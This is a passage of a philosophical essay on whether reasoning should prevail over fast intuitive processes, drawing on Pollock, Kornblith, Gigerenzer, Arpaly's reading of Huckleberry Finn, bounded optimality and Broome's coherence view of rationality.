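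Retracted information has a similar effect. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message suggested that paint and gas cylinders had been in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. When asked to explain features of the fire, many readers still relied on the paint and gas, even if they could remember the correction. These readers are perhaps the closest counterpart in belief to the smoker with her cigarette, because they have the correct information but use the incorrect information when they need an explanation. But the correction removed the only cause the messages had suggested without supplying another, so some readers may have been suggesting a possible story rather than saying what they believed.

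How well corrections work depends on what we compare the result with. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026), part of a dispute over a meta-analysis, distinguishes the effect of a correction from the persistence of the misinformation. Suppose people who have never heard a rumour give it a 20% chance of being true, those who have heard it give it 70%, and those who have heard it and then a correction give it 35%. The correction works, because it lowers belief by 35 points. But the misinformation persists, because belief is still 15 points higher than among people who never heard the rumour. If people have good reason to trust the correction, those 15 points would also have to disappear for reasoning to prevail completely.

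When Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections across a wide range of political issues, the corrections usually moved people towards the truth, even when it was unwelcome. They found almost no sign of the "backfire effect" reported earlier by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, in which correcting a political falsehood could make some people believe it more strongly.

There is also evidence that people reason in favour of their own side. Dan Kahan and colleagues gave people a table of numbers and asked what it showed. People read it less accurately when the right answer went against their politics, and the political divide was widest among those who were best with numbers. Attempts to repeat the finding about number skills have had mixed results. Even if it is correct, it doesn't show people believing something against their own judgement. A man who stops calculating as soon as the table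 seems to support his party never reaches the conclusion he ought to accept. His mistake is in how he directed his thinking, which Pollock came to regard as a practical failure.

### How to compare belief with action

These experiments neither confirm nor refute Pollock's claim that people come closer to full rationality in belief than in action. They measure correction in different units, so nobody can say whether correcting 15% of wrong first answers is better or worse than a small-to-medium change in behaviour. The results also depend on which tasks the researchers chose. Harder puzzles can make people look worse at correcting their beliefs, and weaker temptations can make the same people look more self-controlled.

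A fairer test would give the same people both a question about belief and a paid choice on the same problems. The jelly bean problem would suit this well. Participants would first answer under a deadline while remembering a pattern of dots, to show which tray attracts them. They would then read why the small tray gives better odds and answer a question to check that they understood. This would ensure that everyone who remained in the study knew the small tray gave better odds and had noticed any conflict with their first answer.

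The experimenter could measure belief by asking participants which tray would give a stranger more wins over a hundred draws, and paying for correct predictions. This would be better than just asking for the odds, because people can recite the explanation whether or not they believe it. To measure choice, the experimenter would ask participants to pick a tray for a draw of their own. Half of them should choose before they predict, in case the first response influences the second.

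Suppose that the large tray attracted 200 people at first, and that they all understood the explanation. If 10 of them still predict more wins from the large tray, reasoning has failed to control belief in 5% of cases. Now suppose that 30 people choose the large tray, including 6 of the 10 who predicted wrongly. Those 6 acted on their beliefs. The other 24 acted against theirs, which is about 13% of the 190 people whose beliefs were right. Both failure rates would now be percentages of people who knew better, and the 6 who both predicted and chose wrongly would no longer count as failures of reasoning to control action.

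Experiments should also vary the prize. At the odds I have supposed, choosing the wrong tray costs an average of 3 cents a draw when the prize is a dollar, and $30 when it is a thousand dollars. If people stop choosing the large tray when the prize is large, they were probably indulging a feeling they saw no reason to resist when little was at stake. If they keep choosing it, the case for a failure in action is much stronger.

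Earlier experiments contain several parts of this design. Denes-Raj and Epstein used the trays and the prize, and recorded what people said they knew. Sirota and colleagues had people solve the same problems twice, explained the right answers and varied the cost of correcting a wrong answer. They also asked how confident people were, which comes close to asking what they believed, but in their second experiment the right answer earned no money. Walco and Risen had a similar aim, since they separated recognising an error from correcting it.

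Even the full design would test only mild temptations, since people don't crave jelly beans the way smokers crave cigarettes. To test Pollock's claim in the cases he thought mattered, researchers would need to compare strong cravings with beliefs that people are just as reluctant to give up, such as a mother's belief that her son is innocent.

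## Should reasoning always have the last word?

The mother would fail a test like this if she concluded that her son was guilty but went on believing him innocent. But suppose he is innocent, and her conclusion came from a prosecutor's summary that she couldn't fault, while her belief comes from twenty years of watching how he behaves when he has done something wrong. Then it is no longer obvious that she would be more rational if her reasoning prevailed. Pollock's argument from design doesn't cover her case, because her fast response draws on evidence that her reasoning left out.

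### Who checks the checker?

Hilary Kornblith (2019), in *Don't Think Twice, It's Alright*, argues that people vastly overestimate the value of reflecting on their beliefs. He criticizes Laurence BonJour, who held that we have a duty to reflect critically on what we believe. BonJour imagined a clairvoyant named Norman, who has no evidence of his gift and wakes up believing that the President is in New York. A reliable process produced the belief, but BonJour thought Norman was irresponsible to hold it without reflection.

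Kornblith then imagines having excellent evidence that the President is in New York, because he has read the newspapers and can see the motorcade. He reflects on this evidence and concludes that it is strong. But that conclusion is a new belief he hasn't reflected on, so by BonJour's rule it is unjustified and can't justify the first belief. Reflecting on it would only produce a third belief with the same problem, so nobody could meet the requirement.

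Pollock can accept this, since his agents trust their modules by default. But they presumably have to trust their reasoning by default too, so they need some ground for choosing between the two when they disagree. Pollock favors reasoning because it can take more into account. Kornblith replies, in effect, that it often doesn't. People can keep only a few items in mind at once, and the evidence that comes to mind most easily tends to support what they already believe. Reviewing the evidence usually makes them more confident but, on the whole, no more accurate.

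Such an endorsement can be weak evidence that a belief is true. In an invented example, a woman has 100 beliefs, 80 of them true. On reflection she endorses 95% of the true ones and 85% of the false ones. She keeps 93 beliefs, and 76 of them (82%) are true. She has given up four true beliefs to get rid of three false ones, and if she is now 95% confident in the rest, she is badly overconfident.

Kornblith's most striking evidence comes from experiments on "choice blindness". Experimenters ask people to choose between, say, two jams, and then ask them why they chose the one they rejected. Most people don't notice the switch, and they give reasons as detailed and convincing as those of people explaining a real choice. Kornblith says very few notice, though more do in some studies. When Lars Hall and colleagues secretly swapped supermarket shoppers' jams, the shoppers still caught no more than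 a third of the swaps. Kornblith concludes that we reconstruct our own thinking on the assumption that it was rational, so our account of it misleads us most when we most need correction.

This is weaker evidence against Pollock than it seems. The shoppers were wrong about why they chose as they did, but people can overrule a fast module without knowing what produced its output. For example, anyone who adds up the prices in the bat-and-ball problem can see that the ball doesn't cost 10 cents. Confirmation bias is a more serious problem for Pollock because it affects how people weigh evidence.

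Reasoning also depends on fast processes for its materials. Kornblith (2019), in *Our Rational Nature*, describes walking across campus while deciding what to teach next term. Three topics come to mind. He could teach many others, but most would be poor choices, so it can't be luck that the serious contenders are the ones that occur to him. Some unconscious process has selected them, and he can't choose a topic that hasn't occurred to him. Pollock's picture of reasoning sitting on top of the modules is a little misleading, because reasoning relies on some modules while it overrules others.

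None of this shows that the modules should overrule reasoning. Kornblith thinks that never reflecting would be as bad a policy as always trusting reflection, and that we can learn where reflection helps only through experiments. In the two-response experiments, time to think led people to change some right answers to wrong ones, but it helped slightly overall.

### When a shorter analysis predicts better

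Reasoning can do worse than a quick rule even when it isn't biased towards one's existing beliefs. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have studied a quick rule called take-the-best. Suppose you have to say which of two cities is larger. You rank the clues by how often each has been right, then go down the list until you reach one on which the cities differ. If the first clue is whether a city has a top-division football team, and only one of them does, you choose that city and ignore the other clues. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, instead gives every clue a weight and adds them all up.

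Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared the two methods on 20 sets of real data, including city populations, house prices and school drop-out rates. Each method learned from half of the items in a set and then made predictions about the other half. These were the average results:

| Method | Clues used | Correct on the items it learned from | Correct on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
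| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression explained the old data better and predicted the new data worse. To see how this can happen, imagine that you draw many different samples of past data and use the same method to make the same prediction from each. The method's bias is the distance between the average of these predictions and the truth. Its variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their own average. Together they determine how far off the method will be:

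Expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Noise is the part that no method can predict, so we can leave it out when comparing methods.

Suppose a café can expect to sell 20 bowls of soup on a cold Monday, and the owner forecasts sales from a few weeks of receipts. A simple rule based only on temperature gives forecasts that average 17 bowls, with a standard deviation of 1 from one sample of receipts to another. A formula with a dozen factors gives forecasts that average exactly 20, but their standard deviation is 4, because with so few receipts the formula also fits chance events, such as a coach party stopping on a rainy day. The simple rule's expected squared error is 3² + 1² = 10, and the formula's is 0² + 4² = 16, so the owner should use the simple rule even though its forecasts are too low on average.

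If she had four times as many receipts, both variances would fall to about a quarter. The errors would then be 9.25 for the simple rule and 4 for the formula, so she should switch to the formula. The advantage of ignoring information therefore depends on how much data there is. Giving information less weight may also be better than ignoring it. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed that take-the-best and ordinary regression lie at opposite ends of a range of methods, and in their simulations, methods in between did better than either.

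These results compare longer analyses with shorter ones rather than comparing reasoning with fast modules. You can follow take-the-best slowly on paper, and Gigerenzer's group used considerable reasoning to find out when it works. Pollock could say that a competent reasoner knows when to stop analysing.

This is a fair reply, but it doesn't help someone whose elaborate analysis contradicts her quick guess. She would naturally judge the analysis by how well it explains what she has already seen, and regression beat take-the-best on that test. She needs some other way to tell whether to trust her guess.

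Daniel Kahneman, who made his name studying errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied how experienced fire commanders make decisions, proposed one in a joint paper in 2009. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions:

- The environment is regular enough for the available clues to predict what will happen.
- The expert has had the chance to learn these regularities, through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

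Nurses who sense that a premature baby has an infection before the tests show it seem to meet both conditions. People who pick individual shares for the long term don't meet the first. A judge who decides which defendants to release before trial might not meet the second if nobody tells her what they did afterwards. Kahneman and Klein warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. But if fast modules are black boxes, people have to check the conditions without knowing how the intuition works, and they often can. The mother has had twenty years of practice with her son, though parents rarely find out which lies they missed.

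### Huckleberry Finn's bad conscience

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly objects that an agent is sometimes more rational for acting against her best judgement. Following the judgement might make her seriously irrational, while acting against it would make her only trivially so. The argument appears in a passage from Arpaly's book *Unprincipled Virtue*, which the blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes.

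Arpaly's most famous example comes from Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy of 13 or 14, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Like everyone around him, Huck believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He thinks it over, hoping to find an excuse not to turn Jim in, and finds none. He sets off in a canoe to report him and meets two armed men hunting for runaways. They ask whether the man on the raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them the truth but can't get the words out. He says the man is white and goes back to the raft feeling he has done wrong.

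Huck appears to fail Pollock's test, which he would have passed if he had handed Jim over. He had time to reason and concluded that he should hand him over, but a faster mental process prevailed.

In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) describes two possible explanations for why Huck didn't betray Jim. If he was merely squeamish, he did the right thing by accident. But his time with Jim may have given him plenty of evidence that Jim was a person like himself. If that evidence made him reluctant to betray Jim, even though he never reflected on it, he acted for a good reason without knowing that he had one. That paper concerns whether Huck deserves moral praise. Elsewhere, Arpaly extends the point to rationality by comparing such cases with "dawning", in which people change their minds without deliberation after long exposure to new evidence. We often consider these people rational, and she sees no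 reason to treat action differently.

Sullivan-Bissett (2025), in *Irrationality*, suspects that Arpaly has changed the subject. Philosophers are puzzled by how someone can deliberately choose what they judge to be worse. If Huck's reluctance bypassed his deliberation, he didn't do that, even though his act was inconsistent with his judgement. This may be right about weakness of will, but it doesn't help Pollock much, because his definition depends on whether reasoning prevailed, and Huck's didn't.

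In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Clarke (2020) doubts that Huck ever saw Jim as a person. Near the end of the novel, slave hunters capture Jim, and Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer spend three weeks turning his rescue into a game. They hide a piece of brass candlestick in his food, which badly damages his teeth, and Huck is delighted that it worked so well. Even on the raft, Huck had felt sorry for the stranger who owned Jim's children. Clarke concludes, contrary to Arpaly, that people need conscious deliberation to overcome wrong moral assumptions. *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* offers another reading, in which Huck shows "moral incapacity". Because of the kind of person he takes himself to be, he has no motivation to do what he has judged right.

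Arpaly's argument requires only that a boy like the one she describes is possible, so it holds even if Twain's Huck was different. But Clarke's evidence shows that the same boy's feelings protected Jim on one occasion and did nothing for him on another, so we can't infer from one good result that a fast response is a good guide.

Pollock could also deny that Huck's reasoning favoured betraying Jim. In Pollock's model, practical reasoning is a search for the plan with the highest expected likability, and Huck's conclusion that he had a duty to tell doesn't settle which plan that is. Back on the raft, Huck decides that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up: "the wages is just the same". The two options therefore tie by his own reckoning, and Pollock thinks a rational agent may then choose either one. This reply avoids the embarrassing conclusion that Huck acted irrationally,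 but only because the model leaves out everything that makes his choice admirable.

Pollock can more easily explain an example from the philosopher Robert Audi, which Sullivan-Bissett quotes. John, a strict father, judges that he should keep his daughter at home on Saturday as a punishment. He then sees how upset she will be, lets her go, and feels guilty. But he also firmly believes in being a reasonable parent, and if he had thought for longer he might have changed his mind. Audi argues that John's action is weak-willed but not irrational, because his wider reasons support it. Pollock can say that John hadn't finished reasoning. Pollock can't easily say this about Huck, who is so bad at abstract thought that another hour of it would probably have led him to the same conclusion.

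What could Huck have done better? Hinchman (2012), in *Rational requirements and ‘rational’ akrasia*, starts from two ways of stating the rule that he broke:

- Narrow: if you judge that you ought to do something, rationality requires you to intend to do it.
- Wide: rationality requires that, if you judge that you ought to do something, you intend to do it.

The wide rule forbids only the combination of holding the judgement and lacking the intention, so you can satisfy it by forming the intention or by giving up the judgement. The philosopher John Broome prefers the wide rule because, under the narrow one, if you judged that you ought to do something foolish, rationality would require you to intend to do it.

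Hinchman denies that acting against one's judgement can be rational. But he thinks a person who finds she can't act on a judgement may reasonably take this as a reason to give it up, if she is responding to sensible mistrust of herself and hasn't just become confused or forgotten why she made the judgement. So Huck could have wondered whether something was wrong with his idea of duty. Instead he concludes that something is wrong with him, and resolves to do whatever is handiest from then on.

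Hinchman's proposal fits Pollock's framework quite well. Huck's reluctance would count as a possible defeater for his judgement, and he would decide by reasoning how much weight to give it. But the smoker also feels reluctant when she tries to refuse the cigarette, and she shouldn't conclude from this that smoking is good for her. To use Hinchman's advice, people need to know which of their reluctances are worth taking seriously.

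### Inference without awareness

If Huck was responding to evidence, he was doing so unconsciously. Pollock can't call that response rational or irrational, because he thinks norms apply only to thinking that people can monitor. Quilty-Dunn (2022), in *Unconscious Rationalization*, argues that some unconscious processes are genuine inferences and that we can criticise them as such.

His main example is a classic experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. They had people do a boring task and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell someone else that it was fun. Those who got $1 later reported liking the task more. If people had simply come to associate the task with the money, the $20 group should have liked it more. Quilty-Dunn suggests that the poorly paid participants made an unconscious inference, roughly as follows:

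1. I am smart.
2. Smart people freely choose only worthwhile activities.
3. I freely chose this one.
4. So it must have been worthwhile.

He distinguishes an inference from a fixed process by asking whether the process responds to evidence against its premises. Some flat patterns of dots appear to have depth when each eye sees a slightly different version, and they still do after you learn that they are flat, so the process that produces the depth fails this test. But when experimenters gave people fake personality results saying that they were irrational and immoral, effects like Festinger and Carlsmith's disappeared, as if the people no longer believed their first premise.

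This is suggestive but not conclusive. People who have just read that they are irrational may have a less favorable self-image to protect, so they may feel less discomfort and have no need to infer anything. The evidence for the third premise is also weaker than Quilty-Dunn implies. He says these effects occur only when people think they acted freely. David Vaidis and colleagues tested this in 39 laboratories by having nearly 4,900 participants write an essay against their own opinion. They found no significant difference in final attitudes between those who had been free to refuse and those who hadn't.

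Suppose, though, that some inferences are unconscious. Pollock could still say that a norm is useless to someone who can't tell when she is breaking it. He would have a good point that the norm can't guide her, but an observer could still assess her inference and find it bad. Unconscious inferences also make it harder to say why conscious reasoning should take priority. A conflict between reasoning and a fast module might be a conflict between two inferences, and being conscious doesn't make one of them better.

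### Reasoning with other people

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer an explanation for the bias that worries Kornblith. They argue that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and evaluate others' arguments. On this view, someone who thinks mostly of points in her own favour is doing her part, since her listeners will supply the objections. The bias does more harm when she reasons alone, as Pollock's agent does when it monitors its modules.

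Groups do much better than individuals on Peter Wason's card puzzle. In an experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of people working alone chose the right cards, compared with 75% of small groups.

Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues showed that people are less critical of their own arguments than of other people's. Participants solved reasoning problems and explained their answers, then evaluated other people's explanations. One of these was actually the participant's own, presented as someone else's. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected it. They did so more often when their original answer had been wrong, so they weren't rejecting arguments just because they seemed to be someone else's.

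This partly supports Pollock. The participants could find the faults in their own arguments but hadn't used that ability the first time. A person can imitate the experiment by putting a draft away for a month or asking a friend to criticize it. From the design stance, it also doesn't matter much what reasoning evolved to do, because a designer can put it to another use. But she would be unwise to build an agent that lets its first private conclusion overrule its modules before it has heard some objections.

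### Trusting a module on principle

A goalkeeper might study her record, find that she saves more penalties when she dives on instinct than when she tries to predict the shot, and decide to ignore her predictions in future. At the next penalty she can't help working out that the striker will shoot to the left, but she feels an urge to dive right and follows it. Has she acted against her reasoning?

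Pollock could say that it didn't, because she decided by reasoning to adopt a policy of trusting her instinct. On his theory of defeaters, the goalkeeper's poor record at predicting shots undercuts her conclusion about this one, just as a mathematician's experience of long proofs undercuts a proof that looks valid. Once she takes her record into account, she no longer has a conclusion that conflicts with her instinct, so reasoning keeps its authority even though she defers to a module.

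To see when such a policy pays, return to the agent with 100 decisions, whose module was right in only 8 of the 20 cases with a warning sign. Reasoning was right in 18 of them, which made it worth the 2 points it took off the score each time. Now suppose that reasoning is right in *r* of the 20 instead. Compared with trusting the module, reasoning in all 20 cases changes the score by

10 × (*r* − 8) − 2 × 20 = 10*r* − 120

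which is positive only if *r* is more than 12. If reasoning is right in 10 cases, the agent scores 780 with it and 800 without it. It should therefore ignore the warning signs, although its module is usually wrong when they appear.

But this doesn't yet count against the supremacy of reasoning. With *r* at 10, reasoning is still right more often than the module, and the agent should skip it only because it uses up 2 points. If the agent has already reasoned, by mistake or out of curiosity, it has already lost the 2 points and should follow its conclusion. Under Pollock's definition, a conclusion should prevail once the agent has reached it, but the agent doesn't always have to try to reach one. The agent should disregard a conclusion it has reached only if *r* is below 8. The goalkeeper is in that position, because her predictions are worse than her instinct even when she loses nothing by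 making them.

To choose the right policy, an agent has to know roughly how often its module and its reasoning are right in the relevant cases, and how much time and effort reasoning takes. An agent whose reasoning is right 60% of the time, which is exactly the break-even rate, will score between 10 and 14 out of 20 about three quarters of the time, so a score of 14 on one batch of cases is only weak evidence that reasoning is worth the effort. The agent also has to learn the outcomes, so it needs the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein say experts need. If Kornblith is right about memory, the agent will remember its successes too easily, so it should write the outcomes down. The mother has no series of similar cases to consult on a question like her son's guilt.

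The reply does not make Pollock's definition empty, because the definition still requires an agent's trust in its modules to depend on what it concludes about them. If deferring to a module can count as being ruled by reasoning, perhaps the smoker can say that she has a policy of deferring to her cravings. But such a policy would have to change with the evidence. The goalkeeper would start using her predictions if her record showed that they had become more accurate. The smoker would presumably go on smoking whatever she learned about the results, so her supposed policy has no influence on what she does, and the definition still excludes her.

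That claim is weaker than Pollock's language suggests, and it does not cover Huck, who has no policy of trusting his feelings and thinks badly of himself for following them.

The argument from design doesn't fully support even the weaker claim. A designer should let an agent revise its trust in a module if the agent is likely to learn something she didn't know when she built it. She might not want the agent to revise its trust in the reflex that pulls its hand away from a flame, because its reasoning would be more likely to introduce a mistake than to find one in her design.

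## How else can rationality be defined for limited agents?

Many theorists who define rationality for limited agents judge an agent by what its way of thinking achieves with the time and brainpower it has. A designer who won't let her agent tamper with its flame reflex has similar priorities, because she cares more about how well the agent does than about which part of it controls its behavior. Other theorists judge an agent by whether its beliefs, preferences and intentions fit together, or by whether it responds to the reasons it has.

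### Stopping at good enough

Simon suggested that a limited agent should set an aspiration level, which defines what counts as good enough, then go through its options one at a time and take the first that meets it. He called this satisficing. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) illustrates it with someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from. The second gamble always pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so she can take it without looking at the remaining five.

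This is appealing because she never has to compare all seven gambles. But the idea doesn't explain why she should hold out for $5. She might have taken a much worse gamble if she had settled for 50 cents, or looked at all seven and found none good enough if she had held out for $20.

In simple cases we can work out the best level. Suppose a woman is looking for a flat. Each flat she views is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 to her, she can view as many as she likes, and each viewing costs her *c*. She should take the first flat worth at least *r*, where

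(10 − *r*)² / 20 = *c*

The left side is the average amount by which the next flat will improve on *r*, counting worse flats as no improvement. She should hold out for at least an 8 if each viewing subtracts 0.2 from her payoff, but accept a 6 if it subtracts 0.8.

Lieder and Griffiths report a similar result by Andrew Caplin and colleagues, who showed that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is the best strategy for some problems where gathering information takes time or effort. But an agent that has to find the best level is maximising, with the time and effort of the search taken into account. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian write that Simon's work produced no general account of how limited agents ought to think. Researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but they left the rest of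 the agent's design fixed.

### From single decisions to whole programs

The statistician I. J. Good defined Type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", whereas Type I ignores those costs. A Type II rational chess player with a minute to move would examine exactly the lines of play that lead it to the best move it can find in that time.

Russell and Subramanian object that picking out those lines may itself take an enormous amount of computing. The driver had the same problem, because working out whether a second of thought was worthwhile would have taken her longer than a second. They allow that Good may have been thinking of the agent's general design, but he discussed the matter one decision at a time.

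Their own solution is to evaluate the program that produces all of the agent's decisions. Let *M* be a machine and L_M the set of all programs it can run. Let **E** be a set of environments in which the agent might find itself, each with a probability. Then V(*l*, *M*, **E**) is the average utility of what happens when *M* runs the program *l* in those environments. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

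l_opt = argmax V(*l*, *M*, **E**), with *l* taken from L_M

where "argmax" means the program that makes V highest. The agent needn't know that its program is the best one, or be able to work this out. Someone or something else, such as a designer or a long process of learning, can have found the program, so the agent has no endless series of decisions about deciding to get through.

Russell and Subramanian give the example of a machine with three procedures for choosing an action. Procedure A takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2, B takes 5 seconds for an answer worth 0.5, and C takes 7 seconds for one worth 0.7. The machine runs its procedures in order and acts on the best answer it has when the deadline comes. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds.

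If the machine runs A and then B, the deadline has a 50% chance of falling when only A has finished and a 30% chance of falling after both have. The program is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running C alone gives the best answers but is worth only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because C usually finishes too late. On a machine twice as fast, C alone would be worth 0.455, and A followed by B only 0.375. So a program that is bounded-optimal on one machine may not be on a faster one.

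A bounded-optimal agent will also make mistakes that it could have avoided. If the deadline falls after nine seconds, the slower machine acts on B's answer when it could have had C's. It did badly on that one decision, but it was still running the best program.

The definition is harder to apply to people than to computers, because it requires a line between the machine, which we take as given, and the program, which could have been better. A man's slow reading probably belongs to the machine, but his habit of losing his temper in meetings could belong to either. If we assign the habit to the machine, we excuse it, and if we assign every bad habit to the machine, nobody will count as irrational.

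### The best use of a brain

Lieder (2020) takes bounded optimality from artificial intelligence and applies it to human beings. On his definition, people are rational if their strategies for reasoning and deciding make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources. Lieder and Griffiths give the formula for a single decision. The best strategy is

h* = argmax { average of u(result) − average of cost(t_h, ρ, λ) }, with *h* taken from H_B

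The symbols stand for the following:

- *h* is a heuristic or other mental strategy, and H_B is the set of strategies that the person's brain, *B*, can carry out.
- u(result) is the utility of the judgement, decision or change of belief that the strategy leads to.
- t_h is the time the strategy takes, and ρ is the amount of mental resources it ties up.
- λ is what one unit of those resources would be worth, for one unit of time, if the person used it for something else.

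Both averages depend on the strategy, the brain, the environment, and the person's starting point, meaning what she has observed and already believes.

λ makes the same strategy sensible on one day and wasteful on another. Suppose a shopper can choose a cooking pot by price in 5 seconds, with a result worth 6 to her, or spend 60 seconds imagining everything she might cook in it, with a result worth 7. If a second of her attention is worth 0.01, the longer method scores 7 − 0.6 = 6.4 and the shorter one 5.95, so she should imagine the cooking. If she is in a hurry and a second is worth 0.05, the scores are 4 and 5.75, so she should go by price.

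She doesn't have to do this sum in the shop. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved the problem for most decisions, and that the solution is often a simple rule. They also give a version of the formula for people who don't know exactly what their environment is like. In that version, the strategy has to do well on average across the environments consistent with what they know.

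Lieder and Griffiths's method could make any behavior look rational, because a researcher whose model makes wrong predictions may revise its assumptions about the mind and try again. If a man never opens his bank statements, for example, a researcher can suppose that he finds it very burdensome to attend to them. But researchers can also use the method to show where people fall short. In one line of experiments, participants judge which way a cloud of dots is moving and try to earn as many points per second as possible. Lieder and Griffiths cite Philip Holmes and Jonathan Cohen's finding that people wait for more evidence than the best strategy requires. At least in this task, then, people seem to think for too long, contrary to psychologists' usual complaint that they think too little.

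Lieder and Griffiths say that resource rationality is a tool for building models of the mind, not a new standard for judging people. But Lieder's wording redefines human rationality, which sounds much more like a standard. Resource rationality competes with Pollock's definition only if it is a standard.

### Where a way of thinking works

Ecological rationality is the fit between a heuristic and the environment in which someone uses it. The idea grew out of Simon's work, and Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed it through studies of rules such as take-the-best, which ignores most of the evidence but predicted new data better than regression. It therefore seems wrong to call the rule irrational just because it ignores evidence.

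However, the verdict can then change when the environment does. The agent with 100 decisions earns 10 points for each right answer, and its module is right in 90% of ordinary cases and 40% of those with a warning sign. If a share *s* of its cases carry the sign, the module earns an average of 9 − 5*s* points per decision. Reasoning about every case earns 7, after a 2-point deduction for the reasoning. An agent that can't tell the two kinds of case apart should therefore trust its module if fewer than 40% of its cases carry the sign, and reason about everything if more than 40% do. If it moves from a place where the share is 20% to one where it is 50%, trusting the module stops being the better policy, even though the agent hasn't changed.

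Reliabilists apply a similar test to beliefs. According to *Rationality* (Sosis and Bishop, 2013), they hold that rational reasoning tends to produce mostly true beliefs, while pragmatists hold that it tends to produce mostly useful ones. Reliabilism handles some difficult cases from the history of science well. In the nineteenth century, Newton's theory, combined with what astronomers knew about the solar system, gave the wrong orbit for Mercury. A physicist like James Clerk Maxwell could still reasonably be confident in both the theory and the observations, even though they couldn't all be true. Reliabilists can approve of believing both because each was produced by reliable methods.

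The reliabilist must also approve of Norman, the clairvoyant who has no idea that he has a gift, and many people find this hard to accept. Another difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem, is deciding which process to assess. When the agent accepts its module's answer in a case with a warning sign, we can describe its process as one that is right 80% of the time across all its decisions, or as one that is right 40% of the time in cases like this one. The second description is clearly more informative here, but usually nobody has sorted the cases in advance.

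### Winning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the website Less Wrong, defines rationality even more directly by its results. In his essay *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, epistemic rationality is "systematically improving the accuracy of your beliefs" and instrumental rationality is "systematically achieving your values". He sometimes calls the latter "winning", but nobody else has to lose, because a person's values can include other people's happiness. He also rejects the idea that rationality means strictly favouring verbal reasoning over feelings. Hunches and urges can also be more or less accurate or useful, so he would readily approve of the driver's reflex.

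Defining rationality as whatever works gives people a test for methods, but they still have to find out which methods pass. A woman who calculates the pros and cons of everything and a man who always follows the customs of his village both want their lives to go well, and each thinks their own method will achieve that. Neither can object to the definition, and accepting it doesn't tell them what to do. Yudkowsky could answer the charge that the definition is therefore empty by saying that he needs the word to state general facts about which ways of thinking lead to truth or value.

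Defining rationality as winning also excludes at least one position that people hold. In Newcomb's problem, you face an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and you may take the closed box alone or both. Someone extremely good at predicting people has put a million dollars in the closed box if they expected you to take it alone, and nothing if they expected you to take both. Many philosophers think you should take both, because the money is already there or it isn't, and taking both gets you an extra $1,000 either way. But people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000, while people who take only the closed box nearly always leave with a million. Yudkowsky would rather have the million, though a defender of taking both can reply that the predictor is rewarding irrational people. That reply makes sense only if being rational is different from winning, so the two sides really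 disagree.

### Order in the mind

John Broome defines rationality without mentioning results. In *Practical reason*, he argues that how rational you are depends only on your mind. Suppose you intend to drink a glass of what you believe is gin, but it is really petrol and nothing has given you any hint of this. You ought not to drink it, but you are just as rational as you would be if it were gin.

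For Broome, a rational person's attitudes are in good order. For example, she intends to do what she believes she ought to do, a requirement he calls enkrasia. She also intends whatever she believes she must do to achieve her ends. Reasoning is one way to put attitudes in order. A woman who intends to stay dry, and believes she must carry an umbrella to do so, can reason her way to intending to carry one. But Broome notes that some automatic process might give her that intention without reasoning, and this would also make her more rational.

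Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, turn this into a formal model. They represent a mind as a set of attitudes, each with a type, such as belief or intention, and a content, such as "it rains". Reasoning forms new attitudes from old ones according to rules. They prove that this kind of reasoning can satisfy some requirements of rationality but not others. For example, a man who believes both that a shop is open and that it is closed needs to lose a belief, but this kind of reasoning only adds new attitudes. Pollock's agents may do better here, because a defeater can make them withdraw a belief. Still, the result suggests that a mind could fail some requirements of rationality even if its reasoning prevailed over every fast module.

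Consistency is also not enough for rationality. Sosis and Bishop point out that someone could make all their other beliefs consistent with a firm conviction that they are Napoleon. They also use an example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, in which Mary is sure that she would see a box of Cheerios if she looked in the closet. When she opens the door, she can't see one. Her beliefs now conflict, and she could make them consistent by deciding that she isn't really looking in the closet, or that she can see the box after all. It would be sensible to give up her belief that she would see the box, but consistency alone gives her no reason to prefer that response.

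Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1986) requires much less order. His agent must make some, but not necessarily all, of the inferences that are appropriate given its beliefs and desires. There is good reason to require some, because if a person never drew any conclusion from what he supposedly believed, it would be hard to see what believing it amounted to. But "some" is vague. A shopkeeper who usually gives the wrong change but gets it right once a week has presumably made some appropriate inferences. Cherniak's condition is therefore better suited to judging whether something has beliefs at all than whether it reasons well with them.

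### Responding to reasons

The man who thinks he is Napoleon seems to go wrong by ignoring the evidence. This suggests that rationality is responding correctly to reasons. The philosopher Errol Lord, whose view Broome discusses, restricts this to the reasons a person possesses. He holds that she possesses a reason when she is in a position to know it.

Lord adds a card to the example of the glass. You believe that the glass contains gin and intend to drink it, but you haven't read the authoritative card right in front of you, which states that the glass contains petrol. Your attitudes fit together, so on the coherence view you may be rational. On Lord's view you are irrational, because you have a decisive reason not to drink and you aren't responding to it.

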